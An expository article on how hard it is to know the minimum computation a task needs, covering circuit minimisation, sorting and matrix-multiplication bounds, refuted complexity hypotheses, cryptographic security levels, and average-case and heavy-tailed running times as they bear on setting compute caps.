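*XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) counts only two-input AND and OR gates, not NOT gates. For example, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has the truth table 0110. It can be computed as "A or B, and not both A and B", which uses one OR and two ANDs. No circuit computes it with only two counted gates, so the answer is "yes" for s = 3 and "no" for s = 2.

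Trying every circuit works for a function this small but soon becomes infeasible for larger ones. A function of six inputs has a table of only 64 entries. If the limit is ten gates, the first gate takes two of the six inputs, which allows 15 pairs. Each input may or may not pass through a NOT, which gives four variants of each pair, and the gate may be an AND or an OR, for a total of 120 options. The tenth gate can also use the outputs of the nine before it, so it has 840 options. Multiplying the options for all ten gates gives about 4 × 10^25 circuits.

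Many of these are the same circuit with its gates listed in a different order. Counting each circuit only once still leaves more than 10^19. A computer that tested a billion circuits a second would need over 350 years to test them all. With 20 gates, the number is above 10^39.

Cleverer methods go further. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth gives the minimum number of gates for all 4.3 billion functions of five inputs. If each gate can compute any function of two inputs, no function needs more than 12 gates. This was feasible because many of the functions are the same apart from relabelled or inverted inputs.

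For larger tasks, the table is too long to write down. Two ten-digit numbers take 34 bits each, so a circuit that multiplies them has 68 inputs, and the table for each bit of the product has about 3 × 10^20 rows. A fast procedure for MCSP would be fast only relative to the table's length, and it would still have to read the table.

### How hard is it to find the minimum?

MCSP is in NP because anyone can check a proposed small circuit by counting its gates, running it on every input and comparing the outputs with the table. Whether MCSP is also NP-complete is an open question. If it is, every problem in NP can be translated into MCSP, and a fast procedure for MCSP would solve them all. Researchers have known since the 1970s that thousands of other problems are NP-complete, but Jackman listed MCSP as unresolved in March 2026 and traced the question back at least 75 years. *OpenAI Math Collection*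 (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October 2026 release, and MCSP is not among them.

Rahul Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (2023) presents what he considers the strongest evidence that MCSP is NP-complete. It translates SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a version of MCSP in which every circuit can consult a random oracle, a function with random outputs. Real circuits have no such function, though cryptographers often treat a good hash function, which scrambles its input, as if it were one.

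Even a very rough estimate of the minimum, which might be enough for someone setting a cap, is probably infeasible to compute. In *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, Allender and Hirahara considered estimates that may be wrong by a factor almost as large as the length of the table. They showed that if one-way functions exist, the problem of computing such an estimate is "NP-intermediate", meaning that it has no polynomial-time solution but is not NP-complete either. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on such functions existing.

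A fast procedure that could tell small minimums from large ones would break cryptography based on one-way functions. Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build small circuits whose tables no fast procedure can distinguish from random ones. A truly random table almost certainly needs a circuit close to the largest size that any table requires, so the procedure could distinguish the two kinds of table by the size of their minimums.

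Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, also used cryptographic assumptions to show that rough versions of MCSP are not NP-complete, for translations that carry solutions across as well as questions. Neither paper rules out Ilango's conclusion about the exact minimum or shows that the rough versions are easy to solve.

All of this evidence is conditional, and proving outright that the minimum is hard to find would be a breakthrough. According to *Cross the hardness-magnification threshold*, an entry in a list of open problems, last checked in August 2026, researchers have shown that one rough version of MCSP needs formulas of nearly N² size, where N is the length of the table. Formulas are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. For general circuits, a bound only slightly above N, such as N^1.01, would imply that polynomial-size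 circuits can't solve every problem in NP, which is a stronger statement than P ≠ NP.

Some conditional results depended on an assumption that has since been disproved. The exponential-time hypothesis was that every program for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Ilango had used it to show that finding the smallest formula is hard. In July, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) relied on it for results about circuits without NOT gates. In October, OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. As Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), conclusions drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other proofs. The arguments from one-way functions don't depend on it.

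Other versions of the problem are closer to what an engineer would face. In Partial-MCSP, the engineer knows the right answers for only some inputs and wants the smallest circuit that gets those right. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this version is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) under translations that may use random choices. Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira had already proved the same for the version with full tables and several output bits, as in multiplication.

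An engineer might instead have a working design and want the smallest equivalent one. For logical formulas, *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* (2026) places this problem at a level that researchers believe is harder than NP. The design is a compact description, so nobody has to write out the table. But a proposed replacement is no longer easy to check, because it must agree with the original on every combination of inputs, and 68 inputs have about 3 × 10^20 combinations.

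Replacing circuits with programs doesn't make the problem much easier. MINKT is the problem of deciding whether a program of at most a given length can print a given string within a given time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) says it is believed to be intractable, though it too is not known to be NP-complete.

These results apply to procedures that must work for every function. They don't rule out finding the minimum for a particular function, as Knuth did for small ones.

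### No procedure can predict every program's running time

Tasks with instances of every size raise a more basic obstacle, because no procedure can take an arbitrary program and decide how fast its running time grows, not even whether the growth is at most n² up to a constant factor. The proof starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is true even of programs that start with no input, as Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025).

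For any such program P, we can build a second program, Q. Given an input of n characters, Q first runs P for n steps. If P hasn't stopped by then, Q stops. If P has stopped, Q counts to 2^n before stopping. If P never stops, Q takes only about n steps on every input. If P stops after, say, 500 steps, Q takes at least 2^n steps on every input of 500 characters or more. A procedure that could decide whether Q's time is O(n²) would therefore decide whether P stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program.

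A small change gives the same result for the minimum itself. Q now answers "no" when n is too small for P to have stopped, and otherwise solves the task from the time hierarchy proof, which no program solves in n² steps. If P never stops, "no" is always right and Q's task is trivial. If P stops, the task takes more than n² steps. So no general procedure can work out how fast a task's minimum grows, even given a correct program for the task.

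Both arguments concern growth over all sizes. A fixed cap makes the question easier, because running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it finishes a particular instance within that limit. Checking every ten-digit multiplication this way would take 10^20 runs, which is possible in principle but impractical. A language model with an output limit always stops, so bounding its computation doesn't require solving the halting problem. It is harder to establish whether the model gives the right answers within that bound. Fortnow observes that, for the most part, people can understand neural networks only by looking at their inputs and outputs.

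Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs and tasks. Karatsuba's count of 3^k multiplications follows from a few lines of algebra, and the lower bound from having to read every digit has an even shorter proof. Each proof relies on an argument that someone devised for that task.

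## What has been proved about the least cost of real problems?

For sorting, an argument of this kind gives the minimum almost exactly. Suppose a program can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. Three items, A, B and C, have six possible orders. Comparing A with B leaves three of them. The next comparison can at best split those three into one and two, and if two remain, the program needs a third comparison. No choice of comparisons can guarantee fewer than three, because each comparison has only two outcomes, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining orders possible.

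A list of n items has n! possible orders (1 × 2 × … × n), and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. Sorting the list therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, in the worst case.

| Items | Possible orders | Lower bound from counting | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 29 | 30 |
| 22 | about 1.1 × 10^21 | 70 | 71 |

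In 1965 Mark Wells showed by computer search that no method can always sort 12 items with 29 comparisons, although counting alone doesn't rule it out. After further searches, the exact minimum is known for lists of up to 18 items, and for 20, 21 and 22. Florian Stober and Armin Weiß found the minimums for 16, 17 and 18 in 2022. The smallest unsolved case is 19 items, for which the minimum is either 57 or 58 comparisons.

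For long lists, the gap hardly matters. With a million items, the counting bound is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 18.95 million. A cap of 19 million comparisons would let merge sort finish on every such list, and it is less than 3% above the counting bound.

This precision depends on the rule that programs may only compare items. If the items are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program can put each one into one of a thousand bins and read out the bins in order. It sorts a million items in a few million steps without comparing any two of them, so a cap on comparisons would not limit it.

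### Multiplying matrices

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices by the school method takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method adds or subtracts some of the matrices' entries to form seven pairs of numbers, multiplies each pair, and combines the products into the four entries of the answer. Two years later Shmuel Winograd proved that six are not enough, so the minimum is seven.

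Multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices by the school method takes 27 multiplications of entries. Julian Laderman found a method with 23 in 1976, and Markus Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. Both the 23 and the 19 are for methods that still work when the entries are themselves matrices, as Strassen's does. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for algorithms, reached 23 but no fewer.

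Because Strassen's method works on matrices of matrices, a program can apply it repeatedly, as with Karatsuba's trick. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this cuts the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million. The growth rate falls from n³ to about n^2.81. Later researchers lowered the exponent in ever smaller steps. Gasarch's list of these records ends with 2.371177, which a Google DeepMind optimiser reached in August 2026. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25.

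*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed in November with a 111-page preprint giving a lower bound of n^2.25/2. The bound disproved a long-standing conjecture that matrix multiplication takes hardly longer than writing down the entries. The exponent is now settled for arithmetic circuits. Gasarch had thought that a few weeks without progress might persuade him that 2.25 was optimal, but it had never occurred to him that someone would prove it.

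Even so, the result gives only a loose limit at a practical size. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the lower bound of n^2.25/2 is about 3 million multiplications, less than one and a half for each of the 2.1 million numbers in the two matrices. Strassen's method uses 282 million, 95 times as many. Someone setting a cap for this size would know the growth rate but would still have to choose a figure between those two.

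### Circuits made of logic gates

Comparison sorting and arithmetic circuits are both restricted ways of computing. A lower bound for circuits of logic gates would be more useful, because they can do anything a processor can do in a fixed number of steps.

Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions need very large circuits, because there are too few small circuits to compute them all. A yes-or-no function of ten inputs is defined by a table of 1,024 answers, so there are 2^1,024 such functions, or more than 10^308. In a circuit with 60 gates, each gate has at most 70 × 70 choices of inputs and 16 possible behaviours, which allows fewer than 10^294 circuits. Fewer than one in 10^14 of these functions can therefore be computed with 60 gates or fewer.

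This argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs a large circuit. For functions that someone can describe and compute efficiently, the proven bounds are tiny. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that one such function of n inputs needs at least about 3.1n gates. That was the highest bound for such functions at the time, for circuits whose gates can compute any function of two inputs. With 68 inputs, as in multiplying two ten-digit numbers, 3.1n is about 211 gates, while a typical function needs about 4 × 10^18.

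Li and Yang proved their bound for a different function, and nobody had proved one as high for multiplication. A circuit that multiplies two 34-bit numbers by the school method takes roughly 6,700 gates. If an engineer set the cap at 211 gates because no theorem showed that more were needed, no known circuit for multiplying numbers of that size would fit.

### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

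In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason for this lack of progress, now called the natural proofs barrier. To prove a lower bound, researchers typically choose a property of a function's table of answers, then show that the function of interest has it and that no function with a small circuit does. Razborov and Rudich noticed that most random tables also had the properties used in existing proofs, and that a program could check for these properties in time polynomial in the table's length.

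Checking for such a property would quickly distinguish random tables from the tables of small circuits. Like a fast procedure for estimating circuit size, this test would break cryptography based on one-way functions. So if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, no proof of this kind can show that a function needs more than polynomially many gates. A successful proof would have to use a property that few random functions have, or one that is infeasible to check.

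An older barrier limits arguments like the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, in which a program runs another program and does the opposite. Those arguments still work if every program can consult the same oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal NP and another that makes them different. An argument that works with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP.

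### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

Algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, are weaker than logic circuits. In November 2026, a major lower bound was proved for algebraic circuits that compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both combine all the products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

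A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. Because of the minus signs, the determinant can be computed with only a few thousand multiplications, using the elimination method taught in introductory algebra courses. The best-known shortcut for the permanent still takes tens of millions of operations at this size, and that number roughly doubles with each extra row and column.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be computed as efficiently as the determinant. The conjecture is usually written VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the set of polynomials that algebraic circuits can compute with polynomially many gates. VNP is a larger set, and the permanent is among its hardest members. For over forty years, nobody proved a lower bound for the permanent that grew faster than n² log n, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).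 Anthropic and OpenAI then published AI-written proofs of the conjecture less than four hours apart.

Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size of

2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))

for the permanent of an n × n matrix. This grows faster than n², n^10 or any other fixed power of n, but it does so very slowly. If we use logarithms to base 2 and set the hidden constant to 1, the bound is n raised to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3). That power reaches 3 when n is about 134 million, and 10 when n is 2^1,000. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the formula gives about 130 operations, which is fewer than the 400 entries that the circuit has to read.

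The theorem implies that any polynomial cap on computing the permanent eventually becomes too low as the matrix grows, but it gives no useful cap for matrices of practical size. It also doesn't apply to ordinary computers, which can inspect the individual digits of a number as well as add and multiply. Fortnow warns that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than logic circuits. For example, a program can try random inputs to quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero. The corresponding question for logic circuits, whether some input makes the output true, is NP-complete. He concludes that the new proof offers no technique for handling the full power of computation, and that P versus NP remains far from being solved.

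### Bounds that rest on an assumption

When researchers can't prove a lower bound outright, they often assume one for a well-studied task and work out what follows. The proofs use reductions, which translate one task into another, as in proofs of NP-completeness. If a fast reduction turns task A into task B, and A has no fast program, then B has none either. Until October 2026, three assumptions supported most results of this kind about the exact exponents of running times.

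The 3SUM hypothesis is about deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The list −8, −5, 1, 2, 7, 11 has three such numbers, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. If the list is sorted, a program can take each number in turn and search the rest of the list for two that bring the sum to zero. For −8, it needs two numbers that add up to 8, and it starts with the two ends of the remaining list, −5 and 11. Their sum is 6, which is too small, so it moves up from −5 to 1. The sum of 1 and 11 is 12, which is too large, so it moves down from 11 to 7 and finds the answer. In a list of n numbers, each number takes at most about n steps, so the whole search takes about n². The hypothesis was that no program could lower the exponent below 2.

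The second task is to find the shortest route between every pair of n towns, given the lengths of the roads. The textbook method tries each town as a stopover on each of the n² routes, which takes about n³ steps. The hypothesis was again that no program could lower the exponent.

The strong exponential-time hypothesis (SETH) concerns SAT, a type of yes-or-no puzzle. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods exist when each clause contains at most a few variables, but their advantage shrinks as the clauses get longer. According to SETH, the advantage approaches zero, so for any ε above zero there is a clause length at which no program can always finish within 2^((1 − ε)n) steps.

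The evidence for all three was mostly that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes he had written about two years earlier. He believed the hypotheses for 3SUM and shortest paths but was uneasy about the evidence. A fast program for SAT would give one for every task in NP, which he considered a good reason to doubt that it exists. A faster program for 3SUM would speed up only the 15 to 20 tasks known to be equivalent to it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow acknowledged that researchers couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but thought a disproof was unlikely soon.

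### How the hypotheses fell

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the first two hypotheses. Its algorithms solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and shortest paths in O(n^2.9995), for whole numbers of reasonable size. Anthropic's Claude discovered the original algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended.

Earlier researchers had already reduced both tasks to computing selected entries of a matrix product. The product of a tall, thin matrix with N rows and D columns and a short, wide one with D rows and N columns has N² entries, but the tasks require only about N²/√D of them, scattered through the product. Calculating each selected entry separately takes D multiplications, for a total of about N²√D. Fast matrix multiplication produces the whole product in slightly more than N² operations. The new algorithm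 takes about N²/D^0.063 operations, which is less than one per entry of the full product.

The new algorithm does this by skipping parts of a fast matrix multiplication. Methods like Strassen's break the product into smaller and smaller products, forming a tree of subproblems, and then combine the results. The new algorithm follows a branch only if a selected entry depends on it. This saves time only if the selected entries share most of the branches they use. With most fast methods they don't share enough, and the same researchers had tried the idea before without success. The idea works with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which calculates two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. Each entry still needs one final subproblem of its own, but it shares all the others with many other entries.

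Researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about n² steps, and shortest paths n³, on certain restricted machines. For 3SUM, the machine could only test whether a weighted sum of up to three of the numbers was positive, negative or zero. For shortest paths, one version could only add lengths and take the smaller of two. The new algorithm does things that these machines can't. It turns the numbers into an unweighted network, partly by hashing them (replacing each with a shorter, scrambled version), and counts its triangles by multiplying matrices. The bounds still hold for the restricted machines, just as the bound for sorting by comparisons still holds when a program sorts with bins.

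In 2019 researchers showed that the n² bound for 3SUM depends on restricting the machine to questions that involve at most three numbers. If each question may involve six, about n log² n questions are enough. This didn't give a fast program, because working out which questions to ask could take much longer.

### What the faster algorithms save

For a list of a million numbers, n² is 10^12 steps and n^1.9992 is about 9.89 × 10^11, so the new method saves 1.1%, ignoring constant factors. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the method to halve the number of steps. For shortest paths between a million towns, the saving is 0.7%.

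The constants would more than cancel these savings. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical. In the simplified version of their matrix method, N has to be at least D^18, so even with D = 4, the smallest value allowed, the tall matrix has at least 69 billion rows. A cap of 10^12 steps for 3SUM on a million numbers could therefore stay where it was. But there is no longer an accepted reason to think the task needs close to 10^12 steps, and a practical method could turn out to need far fewer.

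Simpler versions appeared within weeks. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain. It hashes each number and treats the positions of the 1s in its binary form as a set. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. Their 1s are in different positions, so adding them involves no carrying, and the set for the sum, 111, is the two sets combined. This shortcut fails for 5 and 1 (101 and 001) because their 1s overlap. The program therefore scrambles the numbers at random, repeating the process until any three that solve the puzzle are likely to have been in a form where the shortcut works. Finding which sets combine into which others then takes only addition and subtraction, with the same trick of skipping whatever isn't needed for the selected answers.

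This approach also refuted another hypothesis, about k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers that add up to a target. The best exponent for five numbers had been 3, and Chan and colleagues improved the exponent for every odd k. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed k-SUM for larger k among the problems their technique didn't reach.

SETH was also on their list, but it lasted only three more weeks. OpenAI's algorithm against the exponential-time hypothesis refuted it too, because SETH is the stronger claim. For any fixed clause length, the new method takes about

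2^O(n log log n/√log n)

steps. If we again use logarithms to base 2 and set the hidden constant to 1, the formula gives no saving over trying all 2^n settings for any puzzle with 16 to 65,536 variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use.

Some of the old exponents still stand. The new SAT algorithm doesn't improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which take roughly 2^n steps, or for Subset Sum, which take about 2^(n/2). Chan and colleagues' method doesn't improve k-SUM for even k. Researchers can also rescue some of the old bounds that rested on the refuted hypotheses.

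Suppose a rod-shaped robot has to get from one room to another past n straight obstacles. The best methods take about n² steps, and a reduction from 3SUM had implied that this was close to the minimum. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) recovers this bound, and those for 18 other geometric tasks, by assuming instead that finding four or more evenly spaced numbers (such as 5, 7, 9, 11) in a set of whole numbers up to N takes about N² steps. The old proofs needed almost no changes. The approach doesn't work for another classic task, deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, and the minimum for that task is now an open question.

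Fischer argues that such hypotheses are useful even if they are false, because they show researchers where current techniques stop working. That makes sense for algorithm designers, but it means that a cap based on a conditional bound may reflect what people know how to do rather than what the task requires.

### Security levels

Cryptography depends on estimates of minimum computation. Breaking a system with 128-bit security should take about 2^128 operations, or around ten trillion years at 10^18 operations a second. But nobody has proved that an attack needs that many. The figure comes from the best published attack, so it is an upper bound that people use as if it were a lower bound. Cryptographers also need a typical key to be hard to break, not just the hardest one.

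Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results from July 2026 that changed these estimates by very different amounts. The larger change was for HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At a billion operations a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using the system yet.

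The other result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The model sped up an attack on a weakened version, which has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and it still can't be carried out in practice because it requires someone to obtain 2^105 encrypted messages of their choice.

An estimate of this kind is much easier to correct when the new attack takes little enough computation to run. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES attack takes far too much computation to run. Claude took a week to find it, and Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

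A cap based on a security level would have the same weakness. Suppose an operator had allowed a system 2^50 operations, believing this was far too few to recover a HAWK-256 key. If the system had found the symmetry, it could have recovered a key with about a four-thousandth of those operations.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer systems designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier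 than they had intended.

The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or give a new estimate of the computation needed to break them. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders can't tell whether the estimates fell by a factor of ten or of millions. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The minimum computation needed to break these systems was therefore never as high as people believed.

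## How far is the typical cost from the worst case?

The bounds for sorting and 3SUM describe the worst case, the hardest instance of each size. The instances that arrive in practice may be much easier. For example, sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. But suppose 99 lists in every 100 arrive already sorted. A program can compare each item with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons, and run merge sort only if it finds two items out of order. It then averages less than 1.2 million comparisons per list.

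Either figure can be defended as the minimum for this task. A cap of 1.2 million comparisons is enough for the sorted lists but stops the program on nearly all the others. A cap of 20 million lets the program finish on every list, but it uses only a twentieth of that on the sorted ones.

### Averages need a distribution

A program's average-case cost at a given size is

Σ P(x) T(x),

where T(x) is the number of steps it takes on instance x, P(x) is the probability that x is the instance that arrives, and the sum covers all instances of that size. A task's average-case minimum is the lowest such average that any program achieves. The probabilities together form a distribution, and changing the distribution changes the minimum. If only half the lists arrive sorted, the program above averages about 10.5 million comparisons instead of 1.2 million.

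A task description rarely includes the distribution of instances. Someone setting a cap usually has, at best, a sample of past instances, and one new customer can change the distribution.

Even with a known distribution, an average can be misleading. Suppose a program takes 400 steps on every instance except one in a million, which takes a trillion steps. Its average is about a million steps, 2,500 times the usual 400. In the 1980s Levin proposed a definition that gives such rare cases less weight. Roughly, a running time T is polynomial on average if, for some fixed ε above zero, the average of T^ε/n stays below a constant, where n is the input size. Taking a small power shrinks the longest runs the most. The definition helps classify growth rates, but it doesn't give a number of steps to use as a cap.

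### The simplex method

Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan under limits such as "at most 400 hours of labour". The goal is a weighted sum of the quantities to be chosen, and each limit is a bound on such a sum. The limits enclose a region with flat sides, and if there is a best plan, one can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Each move is called a pivot step, and a pivot rule chooses the edge.

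A bad rule for choosing edges can lead through every corner before reaching the best one. Suppose the goal is to make y as large as possible, where x is between 0 and 1 and y is between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The region has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). One edge leads directly from (0, 0) to (0, 1), where y is largest. But moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1/4) also increases y, and a rule that chooses this edge visits all four corners.

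With d variables, a distorted cube of this kind has 2^d corners. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the standard pivot rule of the time could be made to visit every one. With 50 variables, that takes over 10^15 pivot steps, or about 36 years at a million steps a second. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that researchers have since built bad cases for almost every major pivot rule. But on problems that people solve in practice, the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

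In November 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture that a route of polynomial length always connects any two corners, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. On some regions even the shortest route is longer than that, so no pivot rule can avoid the bad cases entirely. This matters little in practice. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts puts the smallest region in the proof at 10^(10^19) dimensions and adds that real solvers don't keep to exact corners anyway.

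These results are about the simplex method, so they don't set a minimum for linear programming. Other methods have solved it in polynomial time since the 1970s. OpenAI also released a method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Engineers still use the simplex method because it typically needs so little computation.

### Smoothed analysis

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proved that the simplex method takes polynomially many steps on average when the linear program is random. But real linear programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the average and the worst case.

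An opponent first chooses the worst linear program they can find, scaled so that its numbers are not too large. Random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ then changes each number in the constraints slightly. The smoothed cost is the average number of steps after this change, for the opponent's most damaging choice:

max over x of E[T(x + noise)],

where E means the average over the noise. As σ approaches zero, this becomes the worst case. When σ is large, the noise swamps the opponent's choice, and the result is an average over random programs. If the smoothed cost is low, the bad cases are isolated, because a small random change to any of them usually produces an easy one.

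Spielman and Teng proved a bound of about n^86 d^55/σ^30 for n constraints and d variables. This is polynomial, but far too high to use. With 20 constraints, 10 variables and σ = 0.01, it gives 10^227 steps if we set the hidden constant to 1, although such a region has at most 184,756 corners. Bach and Huiberts lowered the bound to

O(σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4))

pivot steps, which gives about 38,000 for the same example. They also proved that the dependence on σ is close to the best possible for any simplex method that moves from corner to corner. Dividing the noise by 100 multiplies the bound by ten.

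Smoothed analysis may still not explain why real problems are easy. Bach, Black and colleagues point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, but the noise added in smoothed analysis makes all of them non-zero. If the noise changes only the entries that were already non-zero, a version of Klee and Minty's example still takes exponentially many steps under one well-known rule. Real entries also don't behave like noisy measurements. In one constraint from a standard test problem, randomly changing the coefficients by 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average.

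Bach and colleagues instead modelled what solvers do in practice, including tolerating small errors and deliberately changing the limits slightly. They proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time under those assumptions. Their explanation rests on better evidence, but someone setting a cap would still have to measure the number of steps.

### Satisfiability in practice

The gap is even wider for SAT, the yes-or-no puzzle behind the exponential-time hypothesis. Engineers translate questions about chip designs, software and schedules into SAT formulas and give them to programs called solvers. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Yet some formulas with only a few hundred variables are too hard for them.

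Random formulas are a reliable source of hard instances. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each of which may be negated. The difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. When the ratio is low, the formula usually has many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. When it is high, the clauses contradict each other so often that a solver can quickly prove none exists. Near 4.26 clauses per variable, random formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) includes tests of a conventional solver on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses peaked near this ratio, at about 320 clauses.

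According to Gomes and Walsh, the peak occurs because guessing one variable's value leaves a smaller formula much like the original, so the solver can detect a wrong guess only after many more guesses. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) found that such formulas were already hard for Kissat, a leading solver, at sizes far below those of the practical problems it can solve.

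Industrial formulas have structure that random ones lack, because people design chips and software in parts. Li and colleagues measured how the variables form groups, and how those groups divide into smaller ones. Using these measures, one model distinguished industrial, random and other kinds of formula with about 99% accuracy, and a second accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time. But nobody had found a measure that both predicts the solving time of most industrial formulas and leads to a proof that they are easy. The term "industrial formulas" therefore describes where the formulas came from, and nobody can write the class down as a distribution.

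Even expert solvers need a generous time limit on mostly practical problems. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) gave each solver 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. The best solver that ran on a single processor finished 327. Judging by its score, it took about 540 seconds on average for each of those. The limit was about nine times that average, but it still stopped the solver on the other 73 formulas.

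### The same instance with a different seed

The computation required can vary even on a single instance, because many solvers make some choices at random, using a starting number called a seed. A solver that guesses one variable wrongly near the start may have to rule out a huge number of combinations of the others before it returns to correct the mistake. With another seed, it may guess correctly and finish almost at once. Solvers limit these delays by restarting with new random choices, which *Bayes DistNet* (2020) credits with speedups of several orders of magnitude.

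Such running times often have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of a run lasting longer than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. A simple example is

P(T > t) = (t₀/t)^0.5

for every t above t₀, the shortest possible time. Half of the runs last longer than 4t₀, so the median is 4t₀. A cap at ten times the median is 40t₀, and the share of runs it stops is the square root of 1/40, or about 16%. The table compares this with an exponential distribution that has the same median.

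| Cap | Runs stopped, heavy tail | Runs stopped, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| The median | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the median | 16% | 0.1% |
| 100 times the median | 5% | almost none |
| 2,500 times the median | 1% | almost none |

This distribution has no finite average. If an operator measures the average under a cap, counting each stopped run as if it had finished at the cap, the result depends on the cap. It is about 12t₀ with a cap of 40t₀ and 39t₀ with a cap of 400t₀. Collecting more runs under the same cap won't correct this.

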